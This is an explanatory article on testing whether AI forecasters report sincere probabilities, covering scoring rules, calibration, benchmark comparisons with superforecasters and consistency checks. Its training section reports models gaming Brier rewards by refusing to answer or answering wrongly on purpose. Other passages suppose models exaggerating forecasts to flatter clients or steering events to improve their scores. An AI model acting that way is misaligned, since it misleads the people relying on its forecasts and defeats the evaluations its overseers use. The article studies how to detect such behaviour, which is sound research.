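The insincere expert and the sincere novice get the same score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster's expected shortfall from the best possible forecast is the sum of an information gap, which comes from evidence she never found, and a reporting gap, which comes from the difference between what her evidence supports and what she says. The novice's shortfall of 0.04 is all information gap, and the expert's is all reporting gap. But a reporting gap doesn't prove insincerity, because a forecaster who misreads her evidence and sincerely reports the wrong conclusion also has one.

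### Small distortions are cheap

The squared penalty makes large lies expensive and small ones nearly free. Suppose the forecaster also gains from stating a high probability, perhaps because a client likes to hear it. Let the gain be b per unit of stated probability, measured on the same scale as the Brier loss. She now wants to minimise

p(1 − p) + (q − p)² − bq

The slope of this expression is 2(q − p) − b, which is zero when q = p + b/2. Her best report is therefore her credence plus half the benefit, up to a maximum of 1. Any benefit, however small, makes some distortion worthwhile.

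If b is 0.1, a forecaster with a credence of 30% does best by saying 35%. Her expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.2125, but the client's added pleasure is worth twice that increase to her. A tester would struggle to detect the exaggeration from her record. Outcomes are so noisy that, even with her sincere forecasts for comparison, the tester would need about 1,300 resolved questions like this one for the extra loss to reach twice its standard error.

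The 12-point rise in the earlier treaty example would need a benefit of 0.24 and worsen the expected score by 0.0144. Detecting that difference in score would take more than 200 resolved questions. Comparing forecasts given to different clients revealed the rise on a single unresolved question, so the comparison is a much more sensitive test for this kind of insincerity.

Giving the score more weight shrinks the distortion but never eliminates it. If the score counts k times as much, the best report is p + b/(2k), so a tenfold increase cuts the distortion from 5 points to half a point.

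### When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof assumed that the credence p stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. The 2025 paper *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points out that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption fails for performative predictions, which influence the events they describe. For example, a respected adviser who announces that a treaty will collapse may persuade wavering governments to leave it.

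Suppose the treaty has a 20% chance of surviving if the adviser says 0%, and each extra point she states adds 0.4 points to its chances. If she says 33.3%, the true chance becomes 33.3%, so she will still believe her forecast after making it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point. But a different report gets the best score. If q is the probability she states, her expected Brier loss is 0.2 + 0.2q², which is smallest at q = 0. An adviser who cares only about her score will therefore say 0% while believing that the chance is 20%. Saying 0% instead of 33.3% makes the treaty's failure more predictable, which improves her score more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

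Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from the expert's beliefs. For yes-or-no questions, if that influence has a known limit, one can design a scoring rule whose best report is as close as desired to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the expert's beliefs once it has been made. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that does deter them in a model with audits.

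Developers can avoid most of the problem by training the model on past events, which its forecasts can't alter. This doesn't help if the trained model later optimizes for its score when making forecasts that governments read.

### Contests and questions that never resolve

A winner-take-all prize can also reward insincere forecasts, even when the scoring rule is proper. In a contest on the treaty question alone, where the lowest Brier loss wins everything, whoever gave the highest probability wins if the treaty survives, and whoever gave the lowest wins if it lapses. A forecaster with a credence of 30%, whose rivals range from 20% to 40%, cannot win if she reports 30%, but by her own estimate has a 70% chance if she reports 19%. More questions make luck less important, but a forecaster who is behind still has reason to exaggerate. Paying every forecaster according to her own score avoids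 this problem.

Gneiting and Raftery found that skill scores, which meteorologists use to express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Some questions never produce an outcome to score. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. If the Democrats lose, nobody can observe what would have followed a win.

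The risk of never being scored makes outside benefits more tempting. If a question resolves with probability r, regardless of the right answer, the best report is p + b/(2r). With the same modest benefit of b = 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of resolution, a forecaster who believes 30% should say 80%. The problem is worse when the answer determines whether anyone keeps score. Nobody would be left after human extinction to penalise a low forecast of it, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should always say 0%.

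The treaty forecast won't resolve until 2040, too late to help a developer who is training a model now. The developer can only train on questions that resolve sooner and hope that the model's habit of stating its real probability carries over to slower ones. Testers who can't wait have to check forecasts against each other or against other respondents' answers.

### Training models on proper scores

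Developers commonly train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and doesn't penalize the model for sounding confident when it guesses. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier loss from the reward.

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states exactly that, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be correct and stating its real confidence in it. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

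Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages, and removed some of the necessary passages to create uncertainty. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Adding the Brier term reduced the gap to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it. A gap of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

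This is good evidence that the reward works, but weaker evidence of sincerity. A separate model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were correct, reached a gap of 0.07 on HotpotQA, which suggests that accurate confidence figures can come from something other than the answering model's own credence.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that the perverse incentive is real. When they trained a small model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy on easy mathematics problems fell below 0.1%, compared with 95% after correctness-only training. The model stated its confidence accurately but had stopped trying to answer, and some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

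The relative weight of the two parts of the reward also matters. If the Brier term is doubled, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With an ordinary logarithmic term instead, the threshold is about 65%. On Tan and colleagues' version of HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, so the model seems to have answered wrongly on purpose mainly where it was likely to fail. They also describe schemes that avoid this problem, including the original equal weighting.

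A model can't do this with a yes-or-no forecast, because it can't choose which event to predict. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore uses the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions and adds a reward for accuracy on questions where the model supplies its own answer. The combined reward gave the best results on these open questions, and the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples.

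Researchers have since trained models on real events. *FutureWorld* (2026) used live questions and the negative Brier score as the reward, and both accuracy and Brier score improved over eight days of training. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched a news archive restricted to articles available on the forecast date. On later events its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, roughly level with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. (These figures add up the errors for every possible outcome. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771.)

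To find out where the gain came from, the researchers gave different models the same fixed sets of articles. With identical evidence, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, while the articles it had chosen improved every model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

Ye and colleagues also found that a popular training method, GRPO, can spoil a proper score. GRPO generates a group of forecasts for the same question and compares each score with the group's average. The standard version then divides by the spread of the scores. For a group of forecasts clustered around 30%, the scores spread more than twice as widely if the event happens as they do if it doesn't, so the division reduces how much the model learns from the less likely outcome. By their formula, a model whose evidence supports 30% would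 be pulled towards about 16%, and the pull would strengthen as its forecasts fell. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened the scores, while accuracy hardly changed, and leaving it out produced better probabilities.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can also encourage a model to give reasoning that rationalises what happened. Damani, Tan, Ye and their colleagues trained on questions without a client who wanted a particular answer, so their results don't show whether a model would shade its forecast to suit one.

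### How accurate the best AI forecasters are

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases of economic and other figures. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and a better score, 0.081, for the superforecasters. Its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that AI systems would match them in November 2026.

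Parity likely came sooner than projected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

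The institute last collected superforecasts for this comparison in 2024. It compares them with AI forecasts on different questions by statistically adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment reported in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters had criticised this, and had pointed out that one of many AI entries would eventually win by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but these objections are fair.

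Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Alexander thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

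A forecaster can be this accurate while stating probabilities well away from her real ones. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. A well-calibrated forecaster as good as the superforecasters could have moved every forecast 14 percentage points away from her real probability and still tied with that system.

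## Checking calibration against past forecasts

A Brier score summarizes a forecaster's whole record in one number, so a forecaster who knows little can get the same score as one who exaggerates. Calibration is one part of that record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she states. Testers can check this for any forecaster with enough resolved forecasts.

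### Calibration curves and calibration error

The tester collects resolved claims, each with the probability the forecaster stated beforehand. She sorts them into groups by stated probability, often ten groups, each 10 percentage points wide. For each group she works out the average stated probability and the share of claims that came true. Plotting the shares against the averages gives a calibration curve, which runs along the diagonal if calibration is perfect. An overconfident forecaster's curve is too flat, because events forecast at 90% happen less than 90% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen more than 10% of the time.

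Expected calibration error, or ECE, sums up the curve in one figure. It is the average gap between stated probability and frequency, with each group weighted by the number of forecasts in it. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0 points |

Half of the forecasts are 20 points off and half are exactly right, so the ECE is 0.10.

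The same table also explains the model's Brier score, which is 0.22. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency. Here it is ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall rate, which is 40% here: ½(0.6 − 0.4)² + ½(0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Higher is better.
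- **Uncertainty** depends only on the events. It is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score for saying 40% every time.

So 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. (The split is exact if all the forecasts in a group are identical, and approximate otherwise.) The model's forecasts contain some information about which events are likely, but half of the benefit is lost because it gives 80% where it should give 60%.

### How many forecasts a tester needs

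Chance alone can produce a gap between the stated probability and how often the events happen. For events given a 70% chance, the observed frequency in a group of n forecasts has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). Testers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. With 30 forecasts in the group, that means a gap of 17 points, and a five-point gap is large enough only with about 336 forecasts. Even then, a real five-point error would reach the threshold only about half the time. Those 336 forecasts cover just one group, so a whole calibration curve this precise takes thousands.

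The forecasts also need to be largely independent. A tester learns little more from twenty questions that all depend on the same election than from one.

ECE is also almost always above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because it counts every gap as positive. Chance errors in different groups therefore add up instead of cancelling out.

### How well calibrated recent models are

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability that the answer was "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120, while the other four models ranged from 0.284 to 0.395 (GPT-5.2). Nel concluded that all five were overconfident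 and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

Only Claude's figure looks usable. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet it put the probability of "yes" above 50% on 299 of them. It was apparently reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had given, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". If so, GPT-5.2 was about 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, which is still overconfident but far less so than the 0.395 figure implies. The other three models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, so we can't conclude from these results that reasoning hurts calibration.

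Claude's answers and probabilities were mostly consistent with each other. Of the 20 events it put at 90% or more, 14 happened, and of the 36 it put below 10%, 7 happened, so it was overconfident at both ends. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.120, but some of that may be luck, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same 300 probabilities would have had an ECE of about 0.06 by chance.

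In September 2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong) reported a larger test of six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. The models saw only the question and couldn't search for news. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate, the overall share of questions that resolved "yes". Claude Opus's score split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty as 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. A reliability of 0.012 means a typical gap of about 11 points between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Its resolution was weaker, at only 16% of what a perfect forecaster would have achieved. On older events, which its training data could have covered, Opus had better resolution (0.048) but worse calibration (a reliability of 0.023), so knowing more didn't make its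 probabilities more trustworthy.

Training can improve calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes an open Qwen model that learned to search for evidence before forecasting. On 265 market questions, it had a lower calibration error than any of the frontier models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. Across several versions of the experiment, training cut the error by 30–40%, such as from 0.170 to 0.103 when the model had neither search nor the market price. Models can also differ in calibration when they predict nearly the same outcomes, as four frontier agents did on the 104 matches in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026).

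Calibration can be far worse when a model forecasts its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated its chance for each problem, then tried to solve them. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts still carried some information. When the researchers paired a problem the model solved with one it didn't, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time.

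That looks like overconfidence, but the request may have contributed. The model was asked to list 100 problems it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and if it expected to solve only 20, it couldn't have filled the list without overstating its chances. Of its 87 forecasts, 42 were just over the threshold, between 50% and 59%, and it solved 2 of those problems. Asking about the same problems without a quota would help show whether the model believed its numbers.

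### A measure of "epistemic honesty"

Some researchers treat calibration as part of honesty itself. In September 2026, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, proposed the Epistemic Honesty Quotient. It uses 3,000 questions that a model should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter ask about things that don't exist, a quarter about events after the model's training data ended, and a quarter about very obscure facts. The rest ask for a value that the researchers have blacked out of a document. The quotient combines three scores:

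| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Share of questions on which the model declines or hedges | 30% |
| Hallucination resistance | Share on which it avoids an unqualified false answer | 45% |
| Calibration | One minus the ECE on the unqualified answers it gives | 25% |

Across 14 models, the quotient ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Models with more restraint weren't reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest restraint (0.28) and the second-best calibration (0.63), while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint (0.86) and a calibration of 0.58.

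These scores are rough. The program that sorted the answers agreed only modestly with human coders, and it understated the models' restraint, apparently less for Claude models than for others. No direct answer can be right for the invented subjects and blacked-out values, so the calibration score there depends only on the model's stated confidence, with lower confidence scoring better.

This kind of honesty also differs from sincerity. Şenol and colleagues want a model's claims to be in proportion to its justification, so a model that says an invented institute exists gets the same mark whether it believes the claim or knows it is bluffing. The quotient can help someone decide whether to rely on a model's answers, but it can't distinguish a mistaken model from an insincere one.

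### Why calibration is weak evidence of sincerity

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while concealing nearly everything she knows. Suppose the earlier expert, who can tell which treaties have a 10% chance of surviving and which have a 50% chance, sees equal numbers of each and says 30% for all of them. About 30% will survive, so her calibration curve will be perfect. Her resolution will drop from 0.04 to zero, but a novice who knew only the average and sincerely reported it would also have a resolution of zero.

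Standard calibration measures can encourage forecasters to report an average instead of their real probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, on these measures, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. The paper also presents a measure without this flaw. It splits the forecasts at a cut-off, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals, and averages the result over all cut-offs. A forecaster gets the best expected result on this measure by stating her real probabilities. But the penalty for always stating the base rate has to shrink as the record grows, because a forecaster who does this is calibrated.

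Someone who forecasts events one after another can also improve her calibration score by misreporting later forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who faces 100 coin flips, then 100 events that she knows won't happen, then 100 that she knows will. She says 50% for each flip, and 56 come up heads. If she is sincere from then on, her ECE is 0.02. If she instead says 50% for 12 of the events she knows won't happen, then 56 of her 112 forecasts at 50% have come true, and her ECE is zero. The paper proves that no calibration measure for sequential forecasts can completely remove the incentive to misreport while still distinguishing calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, though some can make the gain from misreporting tiny. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because it scores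 each forecast separately.

A developer can also improve the curve after the fact. If 60% of a model's 80% forecasts come true, software can replace every "80%" with "60%". In the example with 100 forecasts, this cuts the ECE from 0.10 to zero and the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20, and the model holds exactly what it held before. As Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, note, a rescaling that keeps forecasts in the same order can't make them any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. (Corrections don't always work, either. *CHAIN* (2026) reports that they left more calibration error than its own forecasting method did, and sometimes reduced accuracy.)

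A model can report its confidence sincerely and still be badly calibrated. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled GPT-4.1-mini's answer to each question many times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They trained one version of the model to state that consistency as its confidence, and another to state the accuracy that answers with the same consistency had actually achieved. The second version's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 lower on average, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as the first version's did. If consistency is a fair guide to how firmly a model holds an answer, the first version's reports were more sincere, even though they were worse calibrated.

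Poor calibration isn't good evidence of insincerity either. The small forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. Its calibration curve would look the same whether it was sincerely overconfident or had learned to state more confidence than it had.

### Separating exaggeration from overconfidence

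A tester can often separate those two explanations by drawing the curve twice, once with a reason to exaggerate and once without. She takes several hundred resolved questions from after the model's training data ended, and asks each one in separate conversations. In one version, the client profits if the event happens, and in the other the client has no stake. The events are the same, so their frequency can't differ between the versions. Suppose 60% of the events in some group happened:

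| Model | Average forecast, client profits | Average forecast, no stake | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely overconfident | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Exaggerates for the client | 80% | 60% | 60% |

A tester who sees only the client's version can't tell the two models apart. She should group the questions the same way in both versions, for instance by the no-stake forecast. If she regrouped them by the model's forecasts in each version, she would be comparing different sets of events.

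The earlier comparison of answers would reveal the 20-point shift without any outcomes. The outcomes show which forecast was closer to the frequency, and here they support treating the no-stake answer as the model's real estimate. They don't prove it, because an underconfident model could become better calibrated by flattering its client. A model that exaggerates to everybody would also produce the first row of the table, and more outcomes wouldn't rule that out.

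### From checkable questions to a forecast for 2040

Suppose a model has an excellent record on questions that resolved within a few months. That record supports its 30% forecast for the treaty only if the model forecasts distant events in much the same way as near ones, which it may not. Recent news and an expectation of little change often help with forecasts for next month, while a forecast for 2040 depends more on how long similar treaties tend to last. The model's confidence also has to fall at the right rate as the date moves further away. Any honesty it learned from being scored has to carry over to a question that nobody can score for years, even though the date alone distinguishes that question from the ones used for scoring.

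A tester can check part of this by drawing separate calibration curves for forecasts made a week, a month and a year ahead. Published results mostly concern accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that Brier scores generally get worse further from the event, though some models beat the market at longer lead times. *LEAP* (2026) also found forecasting harder at longer horizons. Calibration needn't get worse too, because a forecaster who knows less about distant events and lowers her confidence to match loses resolution but stays calibrated. Neither paper tests forecasts anywhere near 14 years ahead. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tried questions running to 2028, but could check only whether the answers were consistent with each other.

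There is more evidence on transfer between topics. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on three sets of questions and then tested it on three new ones:

| Questions | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (trained) | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia (trained) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
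| Medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The model's calibration errors were 0.04 to 0.08 on familiar topics but more than twice as large on new ones, so a tester who looked only at familiar topics would have underestimated them. On common misconceptions, training made calibration worse. Learning to rate single answers also didn't help the model judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks together reduced errors on new topics to between 0.13 and 0.15.

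In other experiments, calibration learned on one kind of question did carry over to others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on factual and scientific questions, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on mathematics alone improved it on obscure facts. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) used a large set of questions to train an add-on to predict how consistently a model would answer, then corrected the add-on with only 1,000 answers marked right or wrong. This add-on did better on unfamiliar subjects than one trained on marked answers alone.

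Calibration tends not to transfer between tasks that require different kinds of thinking. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from transferring a model's internal confidence signals between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI agents, although a method trained on seven varied sets of questions did well on an eighth.

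Good calibration across many topics and lead times is therefore a modest reason to take the treaty forecast more seriously. All of these experiments tested whether calibration carries over from one set of checkable questions to another, because researchers can't measure calibration on questions without answers. Direct evidence would require many 14-year forecasts that have since resolved, and today's models haven't existed long enough to have made any.

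A model might say it is 80% confident that cities should charge drivers, but a tester can't check that figure by waiting, because no event would settle the moral question. For the same reason, she can't gather a hundred moral claims that the model put at 80% and count how many came true. Numerical ratings of feelings have the same problem. She can check the model's forecasts of how much traffic a charge would remove or how many residents would support it. However, a model could get all of those right while telling each user whatever that user wanted to hear about the charge itself.

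## Checking forecasts against each other when no outcome is available

A tester can check whether a model's forecasts agree with each other before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a treaty a 45% chance of being in force in 2040 and a 70% chance of not being in force then, at least one of those figures is wrong. The tester needs only two unresolved forecasts for this check, rather than the hundreds of resolved ones needed to measure calibration.

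*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checking a model's answers against each other when nobody can judge them individually. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Whatever Argentina's real prospects, the model should then give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

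A very capable AI can still be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human, occasionally gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image.

### The relations that forecasts should satisfy

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. F(A) is the probability that a model states for an event A. In the table, T is "the treaty is in force in 2040" and R is "the treaty's largest member renews its commitment by the end of 2027".

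| Relation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(T) + F(not T) = 1 | 30% and 70% |
| Paraphrase | F(T) = F(T′), where T′ is T in other words | 30% for both wordings |
| Implication | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A can't happen without B | "In force with all its present members" gets at most 30% |
| Conjunction | max(F(T) + F(R) − 1, 0) ≤ F(T and R) ≤ min(F(T), F(R)) | With 30% for T and 40% for R, both together get at most 30% |
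| Conditional probability | F(R) × F(T given R) = F(T and R) | 40% × 60% = 24% |
| Expected evidence | F(T) = F(T given R) × F(R) + F(T given not R) × F(not R) | 60% × 40% + 10% × 60% = 30% |

The expected evidence rule is the least familiar. It requires today's forecast to equal the average of the two forecasts the model would make after learning whether the renewal had happened, weighted by how likely each result is.

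Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on several of these rules. GPT-4's probabilities for a question and its negation added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the two conditional probabilities of a pair of events, in 58.8% of cases. That figure exaggerates GPT-4's inconsistency, because the researchers took a square root when scoring this rule, so a gap of only 0.04 between two products that should be equal counted as a strong violation.

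### Dutch books

Philosophers and statisticians often explain coherence through betting. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should regard 0.6 as a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple case where exactly one of two things will happen and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who sells her a bet on each collects 1.1 and pays out 1, so she loses 0.1 either way. A set of bets that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

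A set of stated probabilities is coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets, priced at those probabilities, that makes money in every possible outcome. If the set is coherent, every combination of bets has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so none can make money in every outcome. The converse, that every incoherent set allows a Dutch book, is harder to prove.

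Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show a Dutch book against a real set of answers. They had asked a model about a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy one third of a unit |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy one third of a unit |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell one third of a unit |

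The first two events can't both happen, and together they make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167. They add up to 0.7833. Suppose a bettor buys bets on the first two events for a total of 0.2611 and sells a bet on the third for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the bets she bought pays a third of a unit, which is what she owes on the bet she sold. If it falls outside that range, none of the bets pay. Either way, she keeps 0.011 per unit staked.

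Andrews and Sarkar show that the best guaranteed profit per unit staked is also the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Here, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent. No money is at stake in any of these studies, and the profit only measures incoherence.

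### A metric and a pipeline for testing forecasters

A bookmaker who never changed her prices could lose an unlimited amount to a Dutch book, so measuring inconsistency by the size of the loss requires a limit. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a market maker whose prices move as a trader bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, which is the change in the logarithmic score. The violation is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee across the related questions.

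For a forecast a and a forecast b of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. For the treaty forecasts of 0.45 and 0.70, V is 0.024. The trader secures this profit by moving the first price to about 0.37 and the second to about 0.63.

Even a good forecaster's numbers vary a little, so Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if V is at least 0.01, roughly the score for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but V for those forecasts is 0.057, more than five times as high.

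To run these checks at scale, Paleka and colleagues built an automated pipeline:

1. They took 242 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and generated 2,621 more from news articles.
2. GPT-4o turned these into sets of logically related questions. For rules that need two events, a language model first rated how relevant each pair was, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value in the event of a good Sri Lankan rice harvest.
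3. Another request to a model rejected sets with faulty logic, such as a supposed negation with slightly different conditions.
4. The forecaster being tested answered every question in a separate query.
5. A program calculated the violation for each set.

The pipeline covers ten relations, including the six in the earlier table. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

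These questions had resolved, so Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's consistency with its accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. A positive correlation in the next table means that forecasters with larger violations also tended to be less accurate. The last two columns show how often OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed each check. Because the model is from 2024, its failure rates are now mainly of historical interest.

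| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
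| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

The conditional check stands out because it tracked accuracy on both sets of questions better than the models' error rates on a college-level exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. To pass it, a model has to work out how the probability of one event depends on another, which is much of what forecasting involves, whereas passing the negation check takes little more than subtracting a probability from 1.

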